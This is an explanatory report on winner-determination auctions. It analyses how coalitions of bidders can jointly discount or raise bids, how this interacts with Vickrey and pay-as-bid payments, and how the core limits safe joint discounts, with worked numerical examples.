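# Joint bid changes by coalitions in winner-determination auctions, and the limits on them

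## What is a winner-determination auction, and how can bidders change their bids together?

In a winner-determination auction, bidders bid on many possible outcomes at once, and the seller chooses the feasible outcome with the highest total bid. The name comes from computer science, where finding that outcome is called the winner determination problem. The simplest case is selling one painting to the highest bidder. The format matters more when several things are on sale and a bidder's interest in one depends on which others it gets. For example, a phone company may want a spectrum licence only if it also gets the adjacent one. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Mexico, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum this way. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention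 school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

This report examines what happens when several bidders change their bids at the same time, while most auction theory focuses on what a single bidder should do. A coalition is any set of bidders who change their bids together, whether or not they have agreed to do so and whether or not money passes between them. Collusion is the obvious example, but bids can also change together innocently. Online ad exchanges tell advertisers after each auction how low they could have bid and still won, and if every advertiser acts on that advice, many bids fall at once. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou, 2025) develops much of the theory of joint bid changes with this problem in mind, and its model is general enough to use in the rest of this report.

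### Bids, allocations and winners

An allocation x is a complete description of who gets what. Each bidder i has a value v_i(x) ≥ 0 for every allocation and submits a bid b_i(x) ≥ 0 for each, which may differ from its value. The seller picks an allocation x* with the highest total bid, Σ b_i(x). If bidder i then pays p_i, its utility, or profit, is v_i(x*) − p_i. Economists call this utility quasi-linear, meaning that each extra dollar paid lowers it by exactly one dollar, however much the bidder has already paid. A bidder wins if it has positive value for the chosen allocation and loses otherwise. If two allocations tie for the highest total, the same bidder can win in one and lose in the other.

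In a combinatorial auction, a bidder cares only about the package of items it receives, so in practice it bids by listing packages with a price on each, rather than bidding on every allocation. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, count an allocation as feasible if no item goes to two bidders and no bidder gets more than one package; the seller may keep whatever is left. Multi-unit auctions, which sell several copies of one item, are the special case where all packages of the same size are worth the same to a given bidder. If each extra copy is also worth less to a bidder than the one before, the seller can easily find the winners by sorting all the bids for single copies and accepting the highest ones until the copies run out. Without some such structure, finding the winners is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

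The abstract set of allocations can describe much more than packages. For example, the seller of a video ad break may have to keep two competing shoe brands apart. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), a government takes offers on different ways of dividing and specifying a construction project, then chooses among them.

Two assumptions that recur in this literature have confusingly similar names. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) defines free disposal of goods to mean that having more items never lowers a bidder's value. Agent free disposal means that for any allocation and any set of bidders, there is another allocation in which all of those bidders lose and everyone else's bids add up to at least as much as before. An auction of goods satisfies agent free disposal because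 the seller can drop a bidder and leave its items unsold. A vote on whether to build a road that two neighbours would both use does not satisfy it, because no outcome gives the road to only one of them.

One more piece of notation does most of the work later on. Let N be the set of all bidders. For any set S of bidders, V(S) is the highest total the seller could reach if only the bids of S counted:

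V(S) = max over x of Σ b_i(x), summing over the bidders i in S.

V depends on the bids, true or not, and it never falls when S grows, since no bid is negative.

In a small example, an auction sells two identical items. Bidder 1 offers 10 for the pair and nothing for a single item. Bidders 2 and 3 each offer 10 for one item and nothing extra for a second. Day and Milgrom (2007) use these numbers in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*. Ausubel and Milgrom use the same structure with spectrum licences worth $2 billion, and Lahaie and colleagues use it with one 30-second advertisement competing against two 15-second ones.

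| Bidders whose bids count | Best allocation | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing sold | 0 |
| 1 | Both items to 1 | 10 |
| 2 only, or 3 only | One item to that bidder | 10 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | Either bidder served alone | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | One item each | 20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | One item each to 2 and 3 | 20 |

Bidders 2 and 3 win, with a total of 20. The total would drop by 10 if either of them left, and by the same amount if both left, because bidder 1 would then win the pair. This equal drop causes almost everything unusual about coalitions in this example.

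### What the winners pay

Choosing an allocation does not determine the prices. The simplest pricing rule is pay-as-bid, or first-price, under which each bidder pays b_i(x*). In the example, bidders 2 and 3 pay 10 each and the seller collects 20. If an item is worth 10 to each of them, they gain nothing by winning. Every bidder therefore has a reason to bid below value, and how far below depends on their guesses about the other bidders.

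The Vickrey payment, often called VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, removes the guessing. A winner pays its bid less its own marginal contribution to the total:

p_i = b_i(x*) − [V(N) − V(N∖i)].

Here N∖i means everyone except i. Since V(N) is the sum of all the bids at x*, bidder i's own bid cancels out, and the payment is V(N∖i) minus what the other bidders bid on x*. Bidder i therefore pays the value that the others lose because it takes part, as measured by their bids. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. Ausubel and Milgrom also give an example with several identical units, in which a bidder that wins two units pays 23 because the highest rejected bids from its competitors are 12 and 11.

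In the running example, bidder 2's marginal contribution is 20 − 10 = 10, so under this rule it pays 10 − 10 = 0. Bidder 3 also pays zero, by the same calculation. The seller therefore gives away two items even though bidder 1 offered 10 for them.

This happened in the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) incentive auction of 2016–17, which used the Vickrey rule to price the stage that assigned frequency blocks to the winners. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) recounts that in the area around DeKalb, Illinois and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for the blocks they received and paid nothing, although Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of the blocks that went to U.S. Cellular.

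Why would anyone use such a rule? Because under it, no single bidder can ever do better than to bid its true values. The proof takes a few lines. Fix the bids of everyone except i. Suppose that i submits some bid and the seller ends up choosing allocation x. Bidder i's profit is then

v_i(x) + Σ b_j(x) − V(N∖i), summing over the bidders j other than i.

The last term does not depend on i's bid. The first two are i's true value for x plus everyone else's bids on x, so bidder i wants the seller to choose the allocation that maximises their sum. The seller maximises i's *stated* value plus everyone else's bids. If i states its true values, the two sums are the same, so no other bid can give i a better result. This property is called strategy-proofness. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that, under mild conditions on the values bidders might have, the Vickrey rule is the only one that makes truthful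 bidding optimal whatever the others bid, always picks the most valuable allocation and charges losers nothing.

The proof began by holding the other bids fixed, but they don't stay fixed when a coalition changes its bids together. A partner's bid enters i's profit formula twice, with a plus sign as part of the others' bids on x and with a minus sign inside V(N∖i). Which of the two matters depends on the auction. With one item and bids of 10 and 8, the loser's 8 counts only inside V(N∖i), so the winner would gain 8 if the loser did not bid. In the running example, by contrast, bidder 3's bid helps bidder 2, because it takes both their bids to beat bidder 1's. If bidder 3 bid less, bidder 2 would pay more.

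Even if no single bidder can profit by misreporting its value, a group may profit by misreporting together, so a strategy-proof auction is not necessarily group strategy-proof. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that colluders in a Vickrey auction each bid either their true value or zero, and together never win more items than they would have won by bidding honestly.

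### Discounts and raises

A coalition could change its bids in countless ways. Lahaie and colleagues consider only two, each described by one number per bidder.

A *discount* of π ≥ 0 lowers each of bidder i's bids by π, but not below zero. The new bid on allocation x is max{b_i(x) − π, 0}.

A *raise* of μ ≥ 0 adds μ to every positive bid. A zero bid may become anything from zero up to μ if the bidder has some value for that allocation; otherwise it stays at zero.

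The second definition leaves some raised bids open because discounts destroy information. Suppose a bidder offers 12 for package A, 7 for package B and 15 for the two together. A discount of 9 turns these bids into 3, 0 and 6. A raise of 9 then restores the first and last bids to 12 and 15, but we can't tell from the discounted bids whether the bid for B was 4, 7 or 9, so the definition allows any of these values.

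Lahaie and colleagues also forbid bidders from raising a bid above their value, which is sensible when winners pay what they bid. Under Vickrey payments, a winner's price does not depend on its own bid, so a coalition may have reasons to overbid, and the cap must be removed.

One reason for restricting bidders to constant changes is that a constant discount does not distort what a bidder tells the seller about its preferences among packages. If A was worth 5 more than B before the discount, the bids still differ by 5 afterwards, as long as neither has reached zero. A report is called a truncation if it ranks all combinations of a package and a price correctly and misstates only which of them the bidder would accept. Day and Milgrom prove that a report is a truncation exactly when it lowers the value of every non-empty package by the same constant.

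The better reason is a theorem of Bernheim and Whinston about pay-as-bid auctions. Whatever the other bidders have offered, at least one of a bidder's best replies has the form max{v_i(x) − ρ, 0}, which is the bidder's true value for outcome x minus a discount of ρ, but never less than zero. Later writers call this a profit-target bid, since the bidder in effect demands a profit of ρ from any outcome it pays for. Bernheim and Whinston called it a "truthful" strategy because the differences between the bidder's positive bids equal the differences between its true values, even though each of those bids is ρ below the true value.

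A bidder can replace any best reply with a profit-target bid and earn the same profit. If the best reply leads to allocation x⁰ and a profit of ρ, the profit-target bid for ρ puts the same amount on x⁰. If the seller still picks x⁰ after the switch, the bidder still earns ρ. If the seller picks another allocation x′ instead, then (leaving ties aside) the new bid on x′ must be higher than the old one, and so above zero. The bidder again earns ρ, because a profit-target bid yields exactly that profit wherever it is above zero.

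A bidder in a pay-as-bid auction can therefore choose just one number, its discount. Choosing the right discount requires knowing the other bids, and Bernheim and Whinston assume that bidders know each other's values. Day and Milgrom extend the result to every core-selecting auction, a family of payment rules that includes pay-as-bid and in which the seller never turns down a better offer from a group of losers. In these auctions, if ties are broken in the bidder's favor, a best discount equals the bidder's Vickrey profit.

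The theorem, however, is about one bidder responding to fixed bids, not about coalitions. A group may well prefer a different kind of change. For example, a bidder for identical items might keep its full bid for the first unit and lower only its bid for the second, which a constant discount cannot do. Limits on discounts and raises therefore cover an important family of joint changes, but not all of them.

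### Three questions about a joint change

In the running example, suppose the opening bids are everyone's true values. Bidders 2 and 3 then each take a discount of 4 and bid 6. Three things might have happened, and they are easy to confuse.

When bidders 2 and 3 each lower their bid from 10 to 6, the total value of the winning allocation falls from 20 to 12. They still win, because 12 beats bidder 1's offer of 10. Whether they gain depends on the payment rule. Under pay-as-bid, each pays 6 instead of 10 and so gains 4. Under Vickrey payments, each is worse off, paying 4 instead of nothing. Bidder 2 pays 4 because the other bidders could reach a total of 10 without it but get only 6 with it, and the same calculation applies to bidder 3.

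If both bidders discount their bids by 6, they each bid 4. Their total of 8 is less than 10, so bidder 1 wins both items. If only one of them had discounted by 6, the total would have been 14 and both would still have won.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. If bidder 1 raises its bid for the pair from 10 to 15, it still loses, the winning total stays at 20, and its own profit stays at zero. But under Vickrey payments, bidders 2 and 3 now pay 5 each.

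## How much can a coalition change the value of the winning allocation?

A coalition can change the winning allocation's total bid by at most the sum of its members' largest bid changes. Suppose bidder 2 changes each of its bids by at most 3, and bidder 3 changes each of its bids by at most 4. The winning total then changes by at most 7, regardless of how many items are on sale or how the bidders value packages.

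To see why, imagine that the seller writes down a total for every feasible allocation and picks the largest. After the change, each total on the list is within 7 of what it was, so the largest is within 7 of the old largest. In symbols, if member i changes none of its bids by more than δ_i, and V′ is the new winning total, then

|V′ − V(N)| ≤ Σ δ_i, summing over the members of the coalition.

This sum bound needs almost no assumptions. The members may raise some bids and lower others, by different amounts on different packages, and their original bids need not be honest. Day and Milgrom use the one-bidder case in an equilibrium proof, where a bidder who drops a discount of π and returns to bidding its true values can add at most π to the total of any allocation.

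In the running example, bidders 2 and 3 win with bids of 10 each against bidder 1's bid of 10 for the pair. When both winners discounted their bids by 4, the total fell by 8, the sum of the discounts. If both discount by 10, the bound allows the total to fall by 20, but it falls by only 10 because the seller can still sell the pair to bidder 1 for 10.

Adding up the separate effects of two changes doesn't give their joint effect either. In the running example, the total falls by 10 whether one winner or both drop to zero, so the sum is too large. The sum can also be too small. With one item and two bids of 10, neither bidder can lower the winning total alone, but together they can lower it to zero.

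The winning total is also convex in the bids, which means that the winning total for the average of two sets of bids is never above the average of their winning totals. The allocation that wins at the averaged bids has a total equal to the average of its totals under the two sets, and neither of those can exceed the winning total for its set. For example, suppose bidders 2 and 3 both bid 10 on half of all days and zero on the other half. The winning total is 20 on the high-bid days and 10 on the zero-bid days, so it averages 15. If they each bid 5 every day, the winning total would always be 10.

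The value of the winning allocation is convex in the bids, so the first dollar of a joint reduction lowers it the most. As the coalition lowers its bids further, the seller moves to allocations that depend less on the coalition, and each extra dollar lowers the value by less or not at all. When bids rise instead, the first dollars may have no effect because the bidder still loses, and later ones may add their full amount to the value.

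Changed bids can also lead the seller to pick an allocation that is worth less under the original bids, and this loss can be twice the sum bound. Suppose an advertiser bids 10 for a morning slot and 6 for an evening slot, and the seller has room for only one. The advertiser then changes both bids to 8. Each bid has moved by 2, and the winning total has fallen by 2. But if the seller breaks the tie in favour of the evening slot, it has chosen an allocation worth 4 less under the original bids.

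*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) proves a general version of this for an auction in which software predicts the bidders' values. Suppose there are n bidders, and the prediction for each is off by at most δ₁ at the allocation the software predicts is best and by at most δ₂ at the allocation that is actually best. Choosing the predicted best allocation instead of the actual best loses at most n(δ₁ + δ₂) in value. The doubling occurs only if a bidder raises some bids and lowers others. If each bidder only raises or only lowers its bids, the loss is at most the sum of the changes.

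### The exact total after discounts

For constant discounts, a short calculation gives an exact answer in place of the bound. Let S be the coalition and π_i the discount of each member i.

Now imagine that the seller can choose, for each member, either to count its old bid less the full discount or to ignore the member altogether. Since discounted bids stop at zero, the better choice always gives exactly the member's new bid. If S′ is the set of members the seller ignores, the new total for an allocation x is therefore

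max over S′ ⊆ S of [Σ b_i(x) over all bidders i outside S′, minus Σ π_i over the members of S outside S′].

The seller also maximises over x, and the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. So fix S′ first. The discounts are then a constant, and the highest total of bids from everyone outside S′ is V(N∖S′) by definition. This gives

V′ = max over S′ ⊆ S of [V(N∖S′) − Σ π_i], summing over the members of S outside S′.

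Lahaie and colleagues split a coalition in the same way when they prove their main theorem, separating the members whose bids survive the discount from those whose bids hit zero. For bidders 2 and 3 in the running example, the calculation looks like this:

| Members ignored | V of everyone else | Both discount by 4 | Both discount by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
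| Bidder 2 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **New winning total** | | **12** | **10** |

More generally, the new total here is the larger of 20 − π₂ − π₃ and 10, so discounts of 5 each lower the total as much as discounts of 10 each.

The middle rows never matter in this example, but they do in other auctions. Suppose Alice bids 10 for a painting and Bob bids 10 for a clock, while their rivals bid 8 for the painting and 3 for the clock. If Alice and Bob each discount their bids by 5, the painting goes to Alice's rival for 8 and Bob still wins the clock at 5, so the total falls from 20 to 13. In the formula, the 13 comes from ignoring Alice's bid, which leaves 18, and subtracting Bob's discount of 5. The total falls by 7, which is less than the sum of the discounts (10) and less than the fall if the seller ignored both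 bidders (9).

If the seller ignores the whole coalition, the formula gives V(N∖S) with nothing subtracted, so discounts can never push the winning total below V(N∖S). The same floor applies to any other change that keeps bids at or above zero, because the allocation that achieves V(N∖S) is still available and the coalition's bids can't make its total smaller. These changes can therefore lower the total by at most the coalition's joint marginal contribution, V(N) − V(N∖S). Apart from one complication about what happens when bidders leave, a coalition can't lower the total more by discounting than by staying away.

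The formula also bounds the effect of uneven discounts. Lowering bids never raises the winning total, so a member who takes different amounts off different packages, but never more than π_i, lowers the total by no more than one who takes π_i off every package. This bound is at least as tight as the sum bound, and for large discounts it can be much tighter.

### The exact total after raises

When a bidder raises its bids, the winning total goes up only if that bidder wins. The calculation therefore uses the best allocation in which particular bidders win, even if they lost before. For two sets of bidders S and T, let V(S,T) be the highest total of bids from S and T together, among allocations in which every bidder in T wins. If no such allocation exists, V(S,T) is minus infinity, so a maximisation never selects it.

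In the running example, V(N,{1}) is 10, because serving bidder 1 uses up both items. V(N,{2}) and V(N,{2,3}) are both 20. V(N,{1,2}) is minus infinity, because the seller can't satisfy bidders 1 and 2 at once.

Similar quantities appear in optimisation problems outside auctions, such as finding the cheapest route through a road network. For any set of elements (here, roads), *Algorithms for Computing Set Tolerances* (2026) defines the solutions that avoid all of them and the solutions that contain all of them. Avoiding a set of roads is like ignoring a coalition's bids, and requiring them all is like making the coalition win. Jäger and Turkensteen (2024), in *Extending the definition of single and set tolerances*, study how far the costs of one or several elements can change while the current solution stays optimal.

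Suppose now that each member i of a coalition T adds μ_i to its bid on every outcome it values. The new total for an allocation x is the old total plus the raises of those members who win in x. Since no raise is negative, this is the same as choosing the best set T′ from among the members who win in x and adding only their raises. Swap the two maximisations as before, and the result is

V′ = max over T′ ⊆ T of [V(N,T′) + Σ μ_i], summing over the members of T′.

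If T′ is empty, the expression is just V(N), so raises never lower the total.

The definition of a raise allows a member to lift a zero bid by less than the full μ_i, in which case the formula gives an upper limit. The formula is exact if every member already has a nonzero bid on every outcome it values, as all three bidders do in the running example.

If bidder 1 raises its bid by 15, the new total is the larger of 20 and 10 + 15, which is 25. If bidder 1 instead raises by 12 and bidder 2 raises by 5, the seller can collect 10 + 12 = 22 with bidder 1 or 20 + 5 = 25 with bidder 2. It cannot use both raises, so the total is 25, while the sum bound allows up to 20 + 12 + 5 = 37.

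Discounts and raises can also happen together. If the members of S discount while the members of T raise, and nobody is in both groups, the same argument gives

V′ = max over S′ ⊆ S and T′ ⊆ T of [V(N∖S′,T′) − Σ π_i + Σ μ_j],

where the first sum runs over the members of S outside S′ and the second over T′. For example, if bidders 2 and 3 discount by 3 each and bidder 1 raises by 5, the bids become 7, 7 and 15, and the new total is 15. Lahaie and colleagues use these same values of V(S,T) to build the bicore, their description of the joint changes that leave the winners in place.

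### Bids above value, and bids on worthless outcomes

Bidders can lower their bids only by a limited amount, but nothing so far limits how much they can raise them. If bidder 1 adds a million to its bid, the winning total goes up by nearly a million. Any limit on raises has to come from the bidders' true values.

Under pay-as-bid, capping bids at value limits how much a coalition can raise the winning total. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (Bosshard and Seuken, 2020) treats overbidding under this payment rule as strictly dominated, meaning that the bidder always has a better option. If no bid may exceed the bidder's value, a coalition member can raise a bid only up to that value, and the winning total can never exceed the highest total of true values. When everyone in the running example already bids truthfully, nobody can raise a bid. If bidders 2 and 3 had started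 at 6 each, they could raise the total from 12 back to 20 but no further.

Under Vickrey payments the cap must be dropped, as the previous section explained, so the winning total no longer has a ceiling. Overbidding is still risky. If bidder 1 bids 25 for a pair it values at 10, it wins, pays the 20 that the others would have bid, and loses 10.

Even then, a weaker restriction can still apply. A bidder may overbid for outcomes it values but must not bid on outcomes that are worth nothing to it. The formula for raises relies on this restriction. For example, bidder 1 has no use for a single item. If it could bid 15 for one, the seller would sell one item to bidder 1 and the other to bidder 2 or 3, for a total of 25. V(N,{1}) excludes that allocation because bidder 1 does not count as winning when it receives something worthless to it.

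A raise puts competitive pressure on the winners only because it favours some allocations over others. If bidder 1 could add 5 to its bid for every allocation, including those that give it nothing, each total on the seller's list would go up by 5 and the same allocation would win. The Vickrey payments would not change either, since the extra 5 enters both halves of each calculation and cancels. Under pay-as-bid, bidder 1 would pay 5 more and gain nothing.

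### Free disposal of goods

Free disposal, in contrast, restricts how a bidder's bids on different packages relate to each other. *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions* gives the usual reasoning that a larger package is never worth less than a smaller one inside it because the bidder can throw away unwanted items for free.

In many auctions, a bidder submits a list of alternative package bids and can win at most one of them. The seller assumes that an unlisted package is worth as much to the bidder as the highest bid on any listed package it contains. If your only bid is 10 for a licence in Wales, the seller assumes you would also bid 10 for Wales and Scotland together.

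A constant discount preserves this ordering. If a bidder offers at least as much for the larger package as for the smaller, the larger package's bid is still at least as high after subtracting π from both and replacing negative results with zero. A full raise also preserves the ordering, because if the smaller package has some value then so does the larger one, and both bids go up by the same amount.

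When a bidder changes its bids by unequal amounts, the largest change may not fully affect the winning total. Suppose a bidder offers 10 for item A and 12 for A and B together, then lowers the first bid by 1 and the second by 5. It now bids 9 for A but only 7 for both. If the seller may leave items unsold, it never needs to accept 7 for the pair, because it can sell A alone for 9 and keep B. For the winning total, the bidder has in effect lowered its bid for the pair by only 3.

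Other uneven changes are consistent with free disposal, and some are profitable. Bosshard and Seuken give an example with two items and three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only the first item, which it values at 1.2 or 0 with equal probability. Bidder 2 wants only the second, which it values at 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. Bidder 3 always values the pair at 1. The auction charges the prices closest to the Vickrey payments that don't reject a better offer from any group of losers.

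When the first item is worth 1.2 to bidder 1 and the second is worth nothing to it, bidder 1 does better to bid 0.5 for the first item and 1 for the pair than to bid only 0.5 for the first item. If bidder 2 also bids 0.5, the two bids of 0.5 together match bidder 3's, and bidder 1 wins the first item and pays 0.5. If bidder 2 doesn't bid, bidder 1 wins both items for 1, because the example breaks ties in its favour, and discards the second. Adding the bid for the pair raises bidder 1's expected profit from 0.35 to 0.45.

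Bidder 1 values either package at 1.2, but bids 0.7 less than that for the item and 0.2 less for the pair. Because these discounts differ, the exact formula for constant discounts does not apply, though the sum bound still does, with δ = 0.7. The advantage of unequal discounts comes from bidder 1's uncertainty about the other bids. Bosshard and Seuken note that if bidder 1 knew those bids, some constant discount would do at least as well.

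What happens if free disposal of goods fails? Suppose the items are bulky machines, and a bidder who has to store whatever it buys offers 10 for one and 7 for two. The sum bound and both exact formulas still hold, since none of the derivations compared a larger package with a smaller one. The difference appears when a bidder leaves and the seller must place every machine with someone. If two such bidders face each other and one leaves, the other has to take both machines, and the total drops from 20 to 7. The first bidder would have done less damage by bidding zero and still taking one machine, because the other's bid of 10 would have remained. (Free disposal also matters for collusion among losing bidders, which a later section covers.)

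### Free disposal of agents

Agent free disposal also fails in the storage example, since the seller can't drop one bidder without lowering the other's bid. But either kind of free disposal can hold without the other. If the seller of the machines may keep unsold ones, it can drop any bidder without hurting anyone else, even though a second machine is a burden to whoever gets it.

The opposite case can occur in a video break with room for one long advertisement or two short ones. Bidder 1 offers 6 for the whole break, and bidders 2 and 3 offer 10 each for half of it. The two short advertisements are two parts of one story, so the seller requires that they run together or not at all. No bidder minds extra airtime, and the seller may leave time empty, so free disposal of goods holds. But the seller can't drop bidder 2 and keep bidder 3.

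Under this rule, discounting a bid to zero and withdrawing it can have different effects, though they have the same effect in an ordinary auction. If bidder 2 discounts its bid to zero, the seller still runs both short advertisements and the total is 10, all from bidder 3. That is V(N∖2), the highest total when bidder 2's bid doesn't count. If bidder 2 withdraws its advertisement, bidder 3's cannot run either, and the best the seller can do is 6. The floor of V(N∖S) on discounts still holds, but a coalition can now lower the total further by withdrawing than by any discount. As Lahaie and colleagues observe, with agent free disposal, counting only the bids of S gives the same answer as requiring everyone outside S to lose.

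Agent free disposal also explains why a floor of zero on discounted bids is usually harmless. Day and Milgrom's discounts have no such floor, so a large discount can make a bid negative. In an ordinary auction this makes no difference, because the seller drops any bidder with a negative bid. In the video break, a bid of −10 from bidder 2 would cancel bidder 3's bid of 10, and the seller would accept bidder 1's bid of 6 instead, so without the floor the total could fall below V(N∖2).

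The Vickrey payments depend on which calculation the seller uses. The lecture slides *The VCG Mechanism* base a bidder's payment on what the others would get if the bidder were absent, not just ignored. In the video break, the others get 6 without bidder 2 and 10 with it, so bidder 2's payment is −4. Bidder 3's payment is also −4, so the seller pays out 8 to run two advertisements. The slides rule this out with a condition called "no single-agent effect", which is close to agent free disposal but concerns one bidder at a time. It requires that, for any best allocation, some choice feasible without the bidder leaves the others at least as well off in total.

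Agent free disposal can fail even without a special rule. Lehmann and colleagues, in their paper on decreasing marginal utilities, assume that bidders care only about the items they receive. Without this assumption, bidder 3 might offer 10 for its slot only if bidder 2's advertisement also runs, so the seller would lose bidder 3's bid by dropping bidder 2. Rules that keep advertisements apart, such as the one for competing shoe brands, do not cause this problem, because the seller can drop either advertisement without changing anything else.

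## How far can winning bidders lower their bids together and still win?

A single winner i can take a discount of at most its marginal contribution, V(N) − V(N∖i), without changing the winning allocation. Suppose it takes a discount of π, no more than its bid on the winning allocation x*. The new winning total is the larger of V(N) − π and V(N∖i), by the formula from the previous section. The total for x* is now V(N) − π, so x* still wins as long as this is at least V(N∖i).

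With one item and bids of 10 and 8, the winner can discount by 2 and bid 8. That is also its Vickrey payment, and the two always match, because the Vickrey payment is the winner's bid less its marginal contribution. Beck and Ott (2014), in *Nash Equilibria of Sealed-Bid Combinatorial Auctions*, accordingly describe the Vickrey payment as the lowest bid that wins the bidder its package. (At exactly 8 the two bids in this example tie, so a careful bidder stops slightly above.)

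If the winner discounts by more than this, an allocation to which its bids add nothing overtakes x*, so the winner does not move to a smaller package. Every allocation in which its new bid is above zero falls in value by the full π, as x* does, so none of them can overtake x*.

In the running example, each winner's marginal contribution is 10, so either bidder 2 or bidder 3 could drop its bid to zero and still win. If both do, bidder 1 wins both items with its bid of 10. If an ad exchange told each winner that it could have bid zero and still won, that would be correct for each as long as the other kept its original bid.

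### The core

The limits on joint discounts come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide the value it creates. Here the players are the seller and all the bidders. Write π_s for the seller's payoff and π_i for bidder i's. A division of the total value is in the core if nobody's payoff is negative and

π_s + Σ π_i = V(N), summing over all bidders,

π_s + Σ π_i ≥ V(S), summing over the bidders in S, for every set S.

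The second condition means that the seller and the bidders in S together get at least as much as they could create by trading only among themselves. Bidders have nothing to trade without the seller, so a group of bidders alone only needs each member's payoff to be at least zero. The core is never empty, because it always includes the outcome where the seller takes everything.

Ausubel and Milgrom justify the core as a standard of competition by imagining brokers who compete to hire the seller and the bidders. A broker keeps the value its recruits create, minus their wages. The payoffs in the core are exactly the wages at which brokers break even and no broker could profit by hiring a different group.

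If bids are honest in the running example, the Vickrey rule gives 10 each to bidders 2 and 3 and nothing to the seller or bidder 1. This division is not in the core, because the seller and bidder 1 would both be better off if bidder 1 bought the pair for, say, 6. If bidders 2 and 3 instead pay 5 each, the seller gets 10, and bidder 1 cannot offer more.

The seller's payoff drops out of these conditions with one subtraction. For any coalition S, apply the second condition to everyone outside S and subtract it from the first. This leaves

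Σ π_i ≤ V(N) − V(N∖S), summing over the bidders in S.

The right-hand side is the coalition's joint marginal contribution. If the members of S kept more than this, the seller and the remaining bidders would do better without them.

These payoffs are also discounts, since a winner who bids its true values less π_i and pays its bid earns π_i. The same calculation applies when the original bids are not honest, but "payoff" then means the original bid less the payment, which may not be the bidder's real profit.

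### Which joint discounts are safe

Lahaie and colleagues prove that the core inequalities describe exactly the joint discounts that leave the winners in place. Give each bidder i a discount π_i ≥ 0. Losing bidders get zero, and no winner's discount exceeds its bid on any optimal allocation. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every coalition S, the discounts of its members add up to at most V(N) − V(N∖S).
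- Every optimal allocation stays optimal, whichever set of bidders applies its discounts.

The exact formula for discounts gives a short proof. Suppose the members of S apply their discounts, and let x* be an allocation that was optimal before. Each member's discount fits within its bid on x*, so the total for x* falls by the full sum of the discounts. The formula also gives the best total available after the change, as a maximum over the subsets S′ of S whose bids the seller might ignore. Allocation x* therefore stays optimal exactly when, for every such S′,

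V(N) − Σ π_i (over S) ≥ V(N∖S′) − Σ π_i (over the members of S outside S′).

The members outside S′ have the same discounts on both sides, so these cancel. What remains is

Σ π_i (over S′) ≤ V(N) − V(N∖S′),

which is the core inequality for S′. Running through every possible S gives every core inequality, and the argument works in both directions.

The inequalities imply the conditions on individual discounts. The inequality for a single bidder i limits its discount to V(N) − V(N∖i), which is zero for a loser and at most a winner's bid on x*, because without that winner the others could still get what they get in x*. The other direction of the theorem needs these conditions as assumptions. Since bids stop at zero, bidder 2 could announce a discount of 1,000 on its bid of 10 and still tie for the win.

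Because bids can't go below zero, every subset also needs its own inequality. A rival allocation may give nothing to some of the members, so their discounts don't lower its total, but every member's discount lowers the total of x*. In the previous section's example, Alice bids 10 for a painting and Bob bids 10 for a clock, against rival bids of 8 and 3. Their joint marginal contribution is 20 − 11 = 9. Discounts of 5 for Alice and 4 for Bob add up to 9, but Alice would lose the painting because her new bid of 5 is below her rival's 8. Her own discount limit is 2, and Bob's is 7.

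The guarantee that the discounts are safe for any subset matters because a bidder often can't tell who else will go through with the plan. Among winners, this guarantee adds no further restriction. If the whole group can discount safely, so can any part of it, because when one member restores its old bid, the value of x* rises by that member's whole discount, and no other allocation's value rises by more.

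This is no longer true when the group includes losers. Suppose Alice and her rival for the painting both lower their bids by 5, Alice to 5 and the rival to 3. Alice still wins, but if the rival backs out of the discount and bids 8, Alice loses. The theorem avoids this problem by giving losers no discount.

Lahaie and colleagues assume agent free disposal throughout, but the proof above doesn't use it, because a bidder that discounts its bids to zero has not withdrawn.

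### Sharing out the discount

In the running example, the theorem limits bidders 2 and 3 to discounts of at most 10 each and at most 10 together:

π₂ + π₃ ≤ 10.

They could take 5 each, or one of them could take all 10. Any split that adds up to 10 is maximal, meaning that neither bidder can take more unless the other takes less. Beck and Ott point out that any single bidder can get its full Vickrey payoff somewhere in the core, but the bidders may not all be able to get theirs at once. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular split, so the bidders have to agree on one or let someone else choose. Lahaie and colleagues mention choosing the most even split, 5 each, as one option.

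The FCC auction in DeKalb and Kenosha had the same structure. Either T-Mobile or U.S. Cellular could have cut its bid to zero alone and, ties aside, kept its blocks, but they could not both have done so because of Dish's bid. Maniyar reports that payments of about $237,000 would have been enough to rule out a side deal between the government and Dish. The two winners could therefore have cut their combined bids from $12.2 million to about $237,000, a reduction of about 98%, and kept their blocks, however they split the remaining amount.

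The members' total savings can also depend on how they share the discount. Maniyar's example of an auction for three items, A, B and C, shows this, though he uses it for a different purpose. Carol offers 4 for A, or 7 for B and C together. Dan offers 1 for C. Erin offers 7 for B, or 9 for A and C together. The best allocation gives A to Carol, C to Dan and B to Erin, for a total of 12.

| Who discounts | V of everyone else | Largest total discount |
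|---|---|---|
| Carol | 9 | 3 |
| Dan | 11 | 1 |
| Erin | 7 | 5 |
| Carol and Dan | 9 | 3 |
| Dan and Erin | 7 | 5 |
| Carol and Erin | 1 | 11 |
| All three | 0 | 12 |

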